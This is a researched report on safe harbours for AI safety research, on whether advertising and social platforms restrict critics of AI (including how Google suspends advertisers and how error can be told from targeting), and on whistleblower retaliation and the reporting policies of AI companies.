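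Companies can make such commitments without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that they publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate against researchers who find flaws. In 2024, after reading an early draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though it left some doubt about which activities this covered.

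In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws to companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research, grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and support researchers if someone else sues them. It covers tests of safety bypasses and unintended outputs, but each organisation chooses whether to enable it, according to HackerOne's documentation. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer in the announcement but did not name any company that had adopted the safe harbour.

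CyberScoop reported at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic generally kept tighter control over outside research. OpenAI chose the members of its testing network and commissioned their work. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic told researchers not to reveal a flaw to anyone else without notice from the company. Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and wanted only to coordinate the timing.

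## Do advertising and social platforms restrict AI critics, and how could one tell?

Public critics of AI often have to reach their audience through a service that an AI developer owns. Google sells advertising on its search engine and on YouTube, Meta runs Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk controls X. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued to stop five leading AI companies, including Google, Meta and the AI business of Musk's SpaceX, from developing new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Some of the largest places where the groups could advertise their lawsuit belong to companies they are suing.

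Meta has also funded opposition to AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* describes a campaign by the American Edge Project, which told Americans that China threatens their country's lead in technology. All this gives the platforms' owners a possible motive for restricting critics. But they would have the same motive even if every restriction were an honest mistake, so the motive doesn't prove that any particular restriction was deliberate.

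Nobody has publicly documented an advertising or social platform restricting a campaign or researcher for warning about AI risk. Small cases may have gone unreported, since a group that loses one advertisement may just reword it.

### From a refused advertisement to a lost account

Refusing a single advertisement is the mildest restriction a platform can impose. The advertiser can usually edit it and try again, and unpaid posts stay up. Refusals are common and often hard to explain. BoardGameWire (2024) reported that Facebook had refused advertisements for a board game about the history of the US Supreme Court. The publisher had budgeted roughly $25,000 for advertising on Meta's platforms and had had the same problem before.

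A political or issue label affects every ad a campaign runs on a subject. Under Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, advertisers on these subjects must verify their identity and add a "Paid for by" notice, and Meta rejects ads without one. A group calling for AI regulation could easily fall under this rule.

In Europe, Meta refuses all political and issue advertising. According to Columbia Journalism Review, it can reject even a headline such as "How can we tackle climate change?" and has turned down promotions for a gardening story and a piece about Notre-Dame. Meta would probably reject an advertisement asking how governments should regulate AI, whatever it thought of the answer.

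Reduced reach is harder to notice, because the post stays up but fewer people see it. When a platform does this on purpose, people call it shadow banning. In November 2024 a Chinese dissident account with 1.8 million followers on X said it believed it had been shadow banned around the anniversary of a wave of protests. The human rights group ARTICLE 19 took up the complaint in *China* (2024). But the account was guessing at the reason, as users generally must, since views also fall when people lose interest.

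An advertising suspension stops all of an advertiser's ads at once. Losing the whole account is worse, because the critic also loses followers, messages and old posts. If the account is with Google, she may lose her email as well.

### How Google suspends an advertiser

Google checks advertisements using both AI and human reviewers. It says its models block clear violations, pass harder cases to the reviewers and learn from their decisions. Google's *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them* lists some of the signals the models use, including account age, the advertiser's behaviour and patterns in the campaign. A new pressure group that opens an account and immediately spends a lot of money may therefore look like a scammer. Google also considers user complaints, so a critic's opponents may be able to draw its attention to her advertisements by reporting them.

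For most violations, Google warns the advertiser at least seven days before a suspension. If the advertiser keeps breaking the same policy, Google pauses the account for three days, then for seven, and then suspends it. For violations it calls "egregious", meaning unlawful or seriously harmful ones, Google suspends the account immediately without warning and does not intend to let the advertiser return.

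Google's *What happens if you violate our policies* explains that the company also suspends related accounts, such as those that share a payment method, and automatically suspends any new accounts the advertiser opens. If several allied campaign groups pay with the same card, one mistake could get all their accounts suspended on the same day, which would look very much like a purge.

Google emails suspended advertisers the policies it believes they broke, with a link to an appeal form. They have at least six months to appeal, but Google makes some prove their identity first and bars them from appealing if they fail verification three times. It reinstates accounts only in "compelling circumstances, such as in the case of a mistake". Google says in *We’ve significantly improved the accuracy of advertiser account suspensions* that it resolves 99% of appeals within 24 hours. That is fast enough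 to save most campaigns if the appeal succeeds, but Google doesn't say how many appeals succeed.

Some of Google's rules could affect AI critics for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* that advertisers who use AI likenesses of singers, athletes or YouTubers face suspension without warning, even if they label the likenesses as AI. The rule is a response to fraud. In 2024, Google permanently suspended more than 700,000 accounts over scams that used AI-generated images or voices of public figures.

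But a fake video of a politician is also an obvious way to warn people about fake videos. Around the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the campaign group The Citizens targeted delegates with AI-generated advertisements attacking the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, as it described in *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023). A group that used a politician's likeness this way on Google today might lose its account under a rule against scams.

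### The closest cases, and the campaigns that ran

The closest case to a platform refusing an AI critic's advertisement concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's AI driving software. The Dawn Project campaigns against the software, which it considers dangerous. In November 2022, shortly after Musk bought Twitter (now X), the group tried to promote a tweet about a full-page newspaper advertisement criticising the software. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, said Twitter refused, according to SlashGear's *Long-Time Tesla Critic Alleges Twitter Rejected His Ad For Political Violation*. Screenshots described by MobileSyrup show that Twitter cited its policy on political advertising. The tweet itself stayed up.

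Musk ran Tesla, so he had an interest in the matter. The group told reporters that Twitter had approved its earlier advertisements and that the group blamed the takeover for the change, according to Gizmodo Australia. That is some evidence of targeting, but a new owner changes many things at once, and a campaign for action against a product could count as political under a broad definition. It would help to know whether Twitter had also refused a safety campaign against another carmaker. O'Dowd has an interest too, because his company sells driving software in competition with Tesla, according to Electrek's *The Dawn Project got in trouble with the feds* (2024).

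Musk's later behaviour makes the accusation a little more plausible. Techdirt's *‘Free Speech Absolutist’ Elon Musk Suspends Critics On ExTwitter* (2024) describes X acting against former Musk supporters who had fallen out with him, but that quarrel did not involve AI risk.

Meta refused advertisements for a debate about AI on Facebook and Instagram at least twice, according to the Steamboat Institute's *Big Tech Forced My Non-Profit to Submit to ‘Misinformation Training’* (2024). Meta rejected the institute's advertisements for breaking its policies, then accepted a blander version titled "AI and our Democracy". Since that title names both AI and a political subject, Meta evidently had no rule against mentioning either. Something else in the original wording must have caused the refusal, or Meta's reviewers were inconsistent.

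Meanwhile, other groups have advertised their fears about AI without any reported trouble:

- The Future of Life Institute, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, launched an $8 million American advertising campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, according to Combs (2026), in *'Protect what's human'*.
- The AI Safety and Governance Fund, which warns that AI could end humanity, says that 5% of the people who saw its best advertisements clicked on them, without any targeting. It also reports that 75% of votes on them on Reddit were favourable. The group uses these figures to raise money, but they do show that its advertisements ran.
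- ControlAI, another campaign group, paid for a collaboration on YouTube that got 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the science show SciShow that got 1.8 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

ControlAI's own YouTube channel did much worse, with just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026. This was probably because few people knew about the channel. Google is unlikely to have been hiding the videos, since YouTube showed ControlAI's sponsored videos to millions of people when they came from creators who already had an audience.

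These campaigns are good evidence against a general ban on warnings about AI. They are weaker evidence of how a platform treats criticism of its owner. Coxon's resignation post spread freely on X, for example, but it attacked OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with Musk's AI business.

### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

On 3 August 2021 Facebook (now Meta) disabled the accounts, pages and data access of a group of its critics at the Ad Observatory, a New York University (NYU) project that studied political advertising on the site. The researchers had asked volunteers to install Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the advertisements Facebook showed them, and used the results to study how the company's advertising system worked and how misinformation spread.

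Clark, a product management director at Facebook, gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (2021). He wrote that the project had collected data by "unauthorized means", against the terms of service, and that Facebook had spent months trying to give the researchers the access they wanted in a way that protected privacy. Rappler's *Facebook disables New York University accounts studying political ads on platform* (2021) quotes his more specific charges that the researchers programmed the extension to evade Facebook's detection systems and collected data including usernames and links to profiles, some of which was not public.

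The researchers, Edelson and McCoy, replied in *We research misinformation on Facebook, it just disabled our accounts* that they collected identifying information only about advertisers, and that Facebook was "using privacy as a pretext to squelch research that it considers inconvenient". Members of the U.S. Senate (2021) wrote to Facebook that independent researchers had confirmed that the extension collected nothing outside the ad's frame. Facebook's and the researchers' descriptions of the data may both be accurate if the usernames and profiles belonged to advertisers, in which case Facebook was protecting the privacy of people who had paid to show their ads.

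Facebook also said it had acted "in line with" a privacy programme required by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. The FTC had imposed new privacy duties on the company after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. But according to ITPro's *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban*, Facebook soon told Wired that the researchers had broken privacy terms it wrote in response to the FTC's order, not the order itself. This weakened an otherwise strong defence, that Facebook was obeying a regulator.

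On 5 August, two days after the ban, FTC official Levine (2021) still objected to the original statement in a letter, *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*. He called the suggestion that the order required Facebook's action "inaccurate" and noted that the company had since acknowledged this. In a passage the senators quoted, he added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook had therefore chosen to apply its own rule and could have made an exception.

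Facebook acted after months of discussion with the researchers, so automated error can't explain this case. Only its motive is in dispute. Given its history, Facebook had good reason to fear any tool that copied data from its pages, and allowing this one might have led others to ask for the same treatment. But it had an equally good reason to dislike research that exposed problems with its advertising, and it damaged its credibility by citing a legal duty that the regulator said did not exist. The evidence for a pretext is considerably better here than in any known case involving a critic of AI.

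### How many suspensions are mistakes?

Most suspensions of advertiser accounts have nothing to do with anyone's opinions. Google suspended 12.7 million accounts in 2023, 39.2 million in 2024 and 24.9 million in 2025, according to PPC Land. Google says in its *Ads Safety Report* for 2024 that it suspended "the vast majority" of the 2024 total before they had shown an ad. Many of these accounts presumably belonged to fraudsters whom Google caught as they signed up. The totals therefore overstate the risk to an established campaign group.

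When judging a critic's complaint, it helps to know how often Google suspends legitimate advertisers by mistake. Google says in its *2025 Ads Safety Report* that it reduced incorrect suspensions by 80% that year, but it does not say how many remain. If 1% of its suspensions in 2025 were mistakes, Google wrongly suspended about 249,000 accounts.

Meta's figures have the same gap. By June 2026, large language models handled about half of the review requests that previously went to people, according to Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. Meta said its models made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many errors the reviewers made. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that when users appealed mistaken bans, another AI system often handled the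 appeal.

An invented example shows why the base rate matters. Suppose that a platform wrongly suspends 1 in 500 legitimate accounts each year, and that it treats critics of AI exactly like everyone else. Each critic then has a 499 in 500 chance of getting through the year without a mistaken suspension. For a group of *n* critics, the chance that at least one of them suffers a mistake is

$1 - (499/500)^n$

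If each account has a 0.2% chance of being wrongly suspended in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension is about 4% among 20 critics and about 63% among 500. A movement with 500 active accounts should therefore expect a wrongful suspension in most years, even if the platform doesn't target critics. The suspended critic will wonder whether she is being punished, and her story will spread because it fits what her supporters already suspect.

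Two suspensions in the same year would be stronger evidence of targeting in a small group of critics than in a large one. In this example, the chance of at least two is less than 0.1% among 20 critics but about 26% among 500. Judging a cluster of suspensions therefore requires knowing how large a group it came from. The group also has to be chosen in advance, because counting only the critics who had trouble makes almost any number look suspicious.

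The calculation assumes that mistakes affect accounts independently, which is often untrue. Campaigners may share a payment card, copy each other's wording or post in a burst on the same day, and any of these could lead an automated system to make the same mistake about all of them. An innocent cluster of mistakes is then more likely than calculated. Filters may also make mistakes about critics more often than about ordinary users, because critics write about weapons, fraud and other subjects that the filters look for.

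### Telling targeting from error

The most useful evidence is usually a comparison with similar accounts. In October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the country's electoral court that Meta was restricting him and favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. The campaign's complaints, which Wallace describes in detail, included one that Meta's translation software had turned a comment calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner" into one calling him a "future president".

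The court compared two candidates for the same office, which is a good way to check for unequal treatment. It ordered Meta to treat them equally, and later gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither. Meta denied any unequal treatment and blamed technical errors. Prosecutors replied that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined Meta's explanation.

Unequal errors can be unintentional, since software can misread one campaign's slogans more often than another's. Bolsonaro's campaign later complained of unfair treatment too. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been restricted compared with Bolsonaro's, while engineers wrote of technical faults. If the report is accurate, the messages support the complaint about unequal treatment but weaken the suspicion that somebody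 ordered it.

Outsiders rarely see such messages unless someone leaks them or a court demands them. They also can't always compare a critic's banned advertisement with the ones Google allows. A Google spokesperson told Poulson, in *Google suspends ad account linked to Atlanta influencer*, that Google removes a suspended account's advertisements from its public transparency portal as standard procedure. Outsiders can then make the comparison only if somebody saved a copy of the banned advertisement.

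As with the dismissals of safety staff, timing alone proves little, because any suspension of a frequent critic will come soon after some criticism. Timing is stronger evidence if someone had an account for years without trouble, criticised the company once, and lost the account the next day. Even then, the criticism may have caused the suspension indirectly, by attracting unusual traffic or a wave of complaints.

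The protest coalition No Kings lost its Instagram account for about 90 minutes on 17 October 2026, at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing and commenting. A protest group is busiest on the day of its protest, so this would explain the timing without censorship. The next day Meta blamed an AI tool that had been reading profiles and posts in bursts, and said its automated protections had acted wrongly. The changed explanation is a reason for suspicion, but Meta had first answered reporters within hours and may simply have learned more overnight.

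The rule that a platform cites can also help show whether a restriction was a mistake. In early 2025 a research centre on reproductive health at Emory University posted an explanation of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. Meta suspended the centre's Instagram account in March, rejected an appeal and deleted the account, according to Fortune (2025). The centre eventually reached someone at Meta, who got the decision reversed. Meta had flagged the account for trying to trade in illegal or restricted drugs. That rule was wrong for a medical explanation, but software could easily have mistaken one for the other. A restriction would be harder to explain as a mistake if the rule had no connection to the post, or if the platform enforced it against nobody else.

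If a platform restores an account after an ordinary appeal, the restriction was more likely an error, since a company trying to silence someone would have little reason to back down so easily. A reversal that comes only after publicity or a personal contact is ambiguous, because a company caught punishing a critic would probably also restore the account and call it a mistake. The Emory centre and Russo, the developer who lost his Google account over a dataset, both went through failed appeals before anyone reviewed their cases properly. This shows that the appeals worked badly, but not whether the restrictions were mistakes.

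### The EU's Digital Services Act and audits of reach

Users in the European Union have a legal right to some of this evidence. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires a platform to give a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The platform must identify the rule and the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automated tools. Because the duty covers demotion, a platform may not secretly reduce a critic's reach as a penalty for breaking its rules. It does not have to explain why its ordinary ranking system shows one post to more people than another.

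Platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. Researchers can use it to count how often a platform enforces a particular rule and how often it does so automatically. But the database doesn't record which users were critics of the platform, so researchers can't use it to directly measure how often critics are suspended.

A user who disputes a decision can complain to the platform, which must not rely on software alone to decide the complaint. She can also go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. These bodies can't bind the platform, but a reasoned finding from outside the company would be far better evidence than an unexplained rejection. On its help page about suspensions, Google tells advertisers in the EU only that they "may have additional redress options".

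The law's data access provisions are more promising for studying many accounts at once. Approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, including risks to freedom of expression. They could in principle check whether critics of AI lose reach more often than comparable users. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, so researchers may not get all the data they request.

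Without internal data, researchers have to audit reach from outside. They can set up test accounts that follow the same people and record whose posts appear, or compare a critic's view counts before and after a certain date with those of similar users. A careful audit can show that a critic's posts reached fewer people than expected, but it can't easily show why. Ranking systems tend to favour posts that people react to, so a long, gloomy post about AI may do badly on any platform, even if the owner agrees with it. Internal records could settle the matter if they showed that someone had restricted the account, and when.

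Advertising refusals are easier to audit, because the platform clearly accepts or refuses each advertisement. A researcher could submit pairs of advertisements that were identical except that one called for regulation of AI companies and the other for regulation of, say, drug companies. If Google or Meta refused the AI version much more often over hundreds of pairs, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The researcher would still have to find out whether a person or a filter had caused it, and would risk losing every account used in the test if they ran it from several accounts without the platform's permission.

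## How often are whistleblowers punished, and do company reporting channels help?

Leading AI companies do not publish how many employees report a danger or what happens to them afterwards. *AI Companies*, a rating by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), found no such figures at any of the six companies it checked: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral. Known disputes can't substitute for these figures, because employees who report a problem and get a helpful answer rarely make the news. Most of the numbers on punishment come from other industries, and the most detailed are in Beri and Baker's study of 30 famous cases.

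### Thirty famous cases

Beri and Baker wanted to advise governments on how to set up an office that receives reports about AI companies. They drew a random sample of whistleblowing cases from 1970 onwards from two lists, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. For each case, they typically spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and press coverage, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the wrongdoing, the report and the motive, leaving a field empty if the sources were unclear.

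The cases came from 15 industries. Intelligence agencies accounted for 20% of them (the US National Security Agency appears three times) and energy companies for 17%. Slightly more than half concerned businesses, and most of the others concerned government bodies. Fraud was the most common kind of wrongdoing, at 23%, followed by safety violations at 20%.

Beri and Baker found that 57–67% of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The lower figure counts the 17 clear cases, and the higher one adds three that were unclear. The most common form was harassment (27–37%), defined broadly enough to include a hostile workplace. Employers unjustly dismissed 20–30% of the whistleblowers, and 13–23% received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% but helped those of 17–30%. Erin Brockovich, for example, earned $2.5 million from the settlement in her case.

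Fear of retaliation discouraged at least 43% of the whistleblowers, and possibly as many as 83%, since the evidence was unclear in 12 cases. All of them reported anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how many other employees stayed silent out of fear. Two other worries, which a law against retaliation does little to address, were about as common. At least 47% feared losing standing among the people around them, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on the report.

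### Why famous cases can't give the general rate

The uncertainty is wider than the range of 57–67%, which accounts only for missing information. With 30 cases, another random draw from the same lists could easily have given a result 18 percentage points higher or lower.

The choice of lists matters more, because punishment helps make a whistleblower famous. An employee who has lost her job can sue, has less reason to avoid reporters and has a more dramatic story. Suppose 1,000 employees report a danger and their employers punish 100 of them. If one in 10 of the punished employees becomes famous, but only one in 150 of the others, there will be 10 famous cases with punishment and six without. A researcher who studied those 16 people would find a retaliation rate of 63%, although the true rate was 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rate found in famous cases could be much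 higher than the rate among everyone who reports.

Beri and Baker point out that their sample is also biased in the other direction, because it contains only people whose reports eventually had some success. The public never hears about an employee who drops her first complaint after a manager threatens her. The famous cases still probably overstate the general rate of retaliation, but nobody can say by how much.

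### Evidence from larger groups

Larger sources cover different people, so their percentages can't simply replace the 57–67%. AIWI's assessment of OpenAI's reporting policy cites research by Kohn and colleagues, who found that internal whistleblowers make up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. On this basis, AIWI warns that reporting internally may increase an employee's risk.

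The share of retaliation cases that involve internal reports doesn't by itself show that reporting internally is riskier, because most whistleblowers report internally first. Even among people who received a reward from the SEC, about three-quarters had reported internally, according to its 2021 report. If nine in 10 whistleblowers report internally, nine in 10 retaliation cases will involve internal reports even when everyone faces the same risk. To compare the risks, a researcher would also need to know how many people used each route without suffering retaliation.

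Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), whom Beri and Baker cite, studied 26 people who had sued over fraud in the pharmaceutical industry. Half of them reported stress-related health problems, such as panic attacks and insomnia. A lawsuit is much harder on a person than a call to a company hotline, so the study is better evidence of how a long legal fight affects people than of what usually happens after a report.

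The largest source, a 2020 study from George Washington University, covered nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American listed companies. Most of these reports must have been too ordinary to reach the press, so the study avoids a bias toward famous cases. Companies that received more internal reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer serious lawsuits. This suggests that reporting channels help companies catch problems early, though well-run companies may both attract more reports and break fewer laws. Fines and lawsuits are also poor measures of how companies treated the employees who reported, so a channel could help the company and still work badly for the people who use it.

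### Do financial rewards help?

Money was part of the motive in eight of Beri and Baker's 30 cases (27%). A moral motive was present in at least 87%, and only Harry Markopolos, who reported Madoff's fraud, may have acted for money alone. But just four of the 30 had used a legal procedure that could have paid them, so the 27% is weak evidence of what a reward would achieve if the law offered one.

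Experiments provide better evidence. A 2023 review by Wallmeier, cited by Beri and Baker, found that financial rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. The experiments conflict on whether payment weakens moral motives. In the pharmaceutical study, the whistleblowers could claim 15–25% of the money recovered, but they named integrity, altruism and justice as their main reasons. People may prefer to give noble reasons, but a reward evidently doesn't stop everyone with moral motives from reporting.

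The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalty that results from their tip. Between 2010 and 2023 its programme brought in more than $4 billion in penalties. In the 2024 financial year it received about 24,980 tips and rewarded 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. Critics say it has far too few staff to sort through the tips. A slow or overloaded office would discourage the many employees who already doubt that anyone will act.

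A similar scheme for AI would have to compete with very high pay. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that California's SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a company's own safety framework. Even a reward of 30% of that fine would be only $300,000, a little over half the median annual pay reported for Anthropic's engineers and far less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker recommend larger percentages for AI whistleblowers unless the fines are high enough to make up for what they might lose. A larger percentage would not be enough here, because the reward has to stay below the fine. Otherwise an employee and employer could agree to break the law, report it and share the profit.

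Rewards are also available only when a company has broken the law, because they are paid out of fines. An employee who reports something dangerous but legal would not receive one.

### What AI employees say about speaking up

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 82% of AI workers surveyed by Movchan Agency had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky, though this result is hard to interpret. More than half had kept quiet more than once. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% named fear of losing equity.

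The survey is weak evidence about safety reporting at companies like OpenAI because it covered "AI workers" broadly, and most people who build AI products don't work for a frontier developer. Its question was also so broad that an engineer who let an exaggerated accuracy figure pass counts the same as one who hid her fear that a model was dangerous. The two reasons are still plausible at those companies, because much of the pay is equity and a dismissed researcher could apply to few other leading companies.

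AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. A large share did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would be useless or even a trap. One wrote that it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. One former insider said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. If so, employees could reveal their intentions just by learning how to report.

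AIWI does not say how many interviews it conducted, and a group that supports whistleblowers probably hears more from unhappy employees than from contented ones, so its findings show that distrust exists but not how common it is. University of Manchester researchers also interviewed engineers at technology, finance, semiconductor and other companies. *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports that engineers often recognised ethical risks but that many lacked the authority, incentives or support to act on them. A hotline would be of limited use to these engineers if their managers already knew about the risk and had accepted it.

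In a more careful survey now under way, AIWI and Coventry University are asking staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta which concerns they have, what stops them from raising these and which channels they know about. The survey doesn't collect IP addresses, and people can leave out their employer's name. To keep out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report but not to compare companies. Staff may answer more honestly because their answers can't help or hurt their employer, but the results won't show whose channels work best.

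### OpenAI's two procedures

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy, in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In January 2026, it replaced the three-page document with a 13-page one (OpenAI, 2026). Employees can use the new policy to report misconduct or an "AI Safety Concern", and the company handles the two quite differently.

OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days. Misconduct includes fraud, harassment and intentional violations of AI safety policy. The company investigates credible allegations and normally updates the employee who reported them within 30 days. If the complaint was about retaliation or harassment, the company may follow up 30 to 45 days after closing the case to ask whether anyone has punished the employee.

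OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns, such as weak safeguards, gaps in testing or new risks from a more capable model, with colleagues in the course of their work. If that fails, an employee can go to the Compliance team, or use an anonymous line that lets the team reply without learning who she is. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. It checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI stresses is not "a formal investigation". If an engineer believes a model is too dangerous to release, Compliance can close her case after confirming that the right executives considered the danger, even if they judged it badly. OpenAI promises to tell her when the review is over but sets no deadline for it.

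Treating safety concerns this way is defensible, because experts disagree in good faith about AI risks and a compliance officer is poorly placed to overrule them. But it gives the employees with the most serious warnings the less demanding procedure.

Staff may also report to government authorities, including regulators and Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The company's list of outside authorities does not include third-party evaluators such as METR, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who warns an evaluator about a danger could therefore commit misconduct if she shares more than her managers have approved. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 is similar.

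AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and judged that the company had at least partly met eight, though OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. AIWI is also willing to criticize OpenAI, and one of its leaders later co-wrote *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which attacked the company over the autumn dismissals.

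AIWI also found serious gaps. OpenAI describes no way to appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. It doesn't make clear whether employees could go to court to enforce its promise not to retaliate where no statute already protects them. Outside the EU, it doesn't promise to ask for employees' consent before revealing their identities. It gives neither staff nor the public any figures on how the system performs.

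### What the other companies promise

Most of what outsiders know about the other companies comes from those companies' own answers to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) contains answers from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none from Meta. The table combines these answers with the documents OpenAI and Anthropic have published.

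| Company | Who can receive a report | Anonymity | Retaliation | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance; for misconduct also managers, HR, Legal and others | Anonymous line with two-way messages | Forbidden, with penalties up to dismissal | None described |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer, or board members if the report is about that officer | Anonymous channel with technical protection | Forbidden, with penalties and an investigation procedure | For retaliation complaints |
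| Google DeepMind | HR, an outside third party or a regulator, among others | Anonymous reporting with technical protection | Forbidden, including blacklisting and lawsuits | For retaliation complaints; staff can also escalate missed deadlines |
| xAI | Legal, HR or a regulator | Anonymous reporting, no technical protection specified | No specific forms named and no penalties detailed | None described |
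| Meta | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

None of the four companies that answered said its policy set out concrete remedies for an employee who suffers retaliation, such as compensation or reinstatement. A company can punish the manager responsible and still leave the employee without work.

Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), but it has since released one for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it uses to manage catastrophic risks. AIWI points out that this is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic has not published the documents that deal with other misconduct. Outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use the reporting channel, which is unusual. Anthropic's *Voluntary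 Commitments* describes two further routes for staff, an emergency system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. Employees can use the forum to raise concerns that the framework doesn't mention, but the anonymous channel was built for reporting breaches of the framework.

Google DeepMind gave some of the strongest answers. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that staff may go to regulators or other outside parties if it misses a deadline. Outsiders cannot check this, because Google has published its general code of conduct but not the detailed internal policies. But in an independent study of reporting systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands, which AIWI cites, Google ranked among the bottom three.

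DeepMind's answers are also hard to reconcile. It told the institute that it fully protects staff who go to outside parties, including journalists and civil society groups, when internal channels fail. It also said that its contracts limit public disclosure. An employee considering talking to a reporter would need to know which applies. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reported that DeepMind staff in London were increasingly frustrated with legally binding restrictions on what they could say.

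xAI promised the least. It said its policy, which is not public, covers only violations of laws and regulations, so an employee who fears a danger that breaks no law can't rely on it. Meta has disclosed that it has a policy, but AIWI counted it in January 2026 among the companies that had not published one, along with xAI and DeepMind.

These documents contain no obvious trade secrets, and businesses in other industries publish theirs. But when AIWI asked AI companies to do the same in 2025, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which did not name the company. Publishing outcomes is also fairly normal elsewhere. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

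### Ratings of "speak-up culture"

Stelling and colleagues graded the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, including "speak-up culture". Companies earned points on this criterion for commitments such as anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI 75%, and OpenAI 25%. They report that eight companies scored 10% or less, but they name five with higher scores, which leaves only seven. Google DeepMind and Meta are probably among the seven.

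These scores are almost the opposite of what the companies' other documents would suggest. OpenAI has the most complete public reporting policy but got 25%, because its safety framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without repeating that policy's promise not to retaliate. xAI got 75% because its framework promises to protect staff who report violations, including to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Yet xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its internal policy didn't name specific forms of retaliation or detail the penalties for it.

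The name "speak-up culture" is misleading because a high score doesn't show whether employees dare to speak. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, and that companies may not follow their written commitments. They also suggest that companies with less advanced models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. A high score is still of some use to an employee, who can quote the promise if the company breaks it.

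### What would measure deterrence?

Fear of punishment keeps some AI employees quiet, by their own account, but the existing surveys can't show how many. No one has shown that a better policy at an AI company led more people to report dangers.

AIWI wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many people complain of retaliation, and what share of whistleblowers later leave. That share should be compared with departures among similar colleagues. If 20% of the people who reported a safety concern had left within a year, that might be normal in an industry where researchers often change jobs, but it would be a warning sign if only 8% of similar colleagues on the same teams had left. A single company may receive so few reports that the figures would identify people, but an outside auditor could combine figures from several companies and years.

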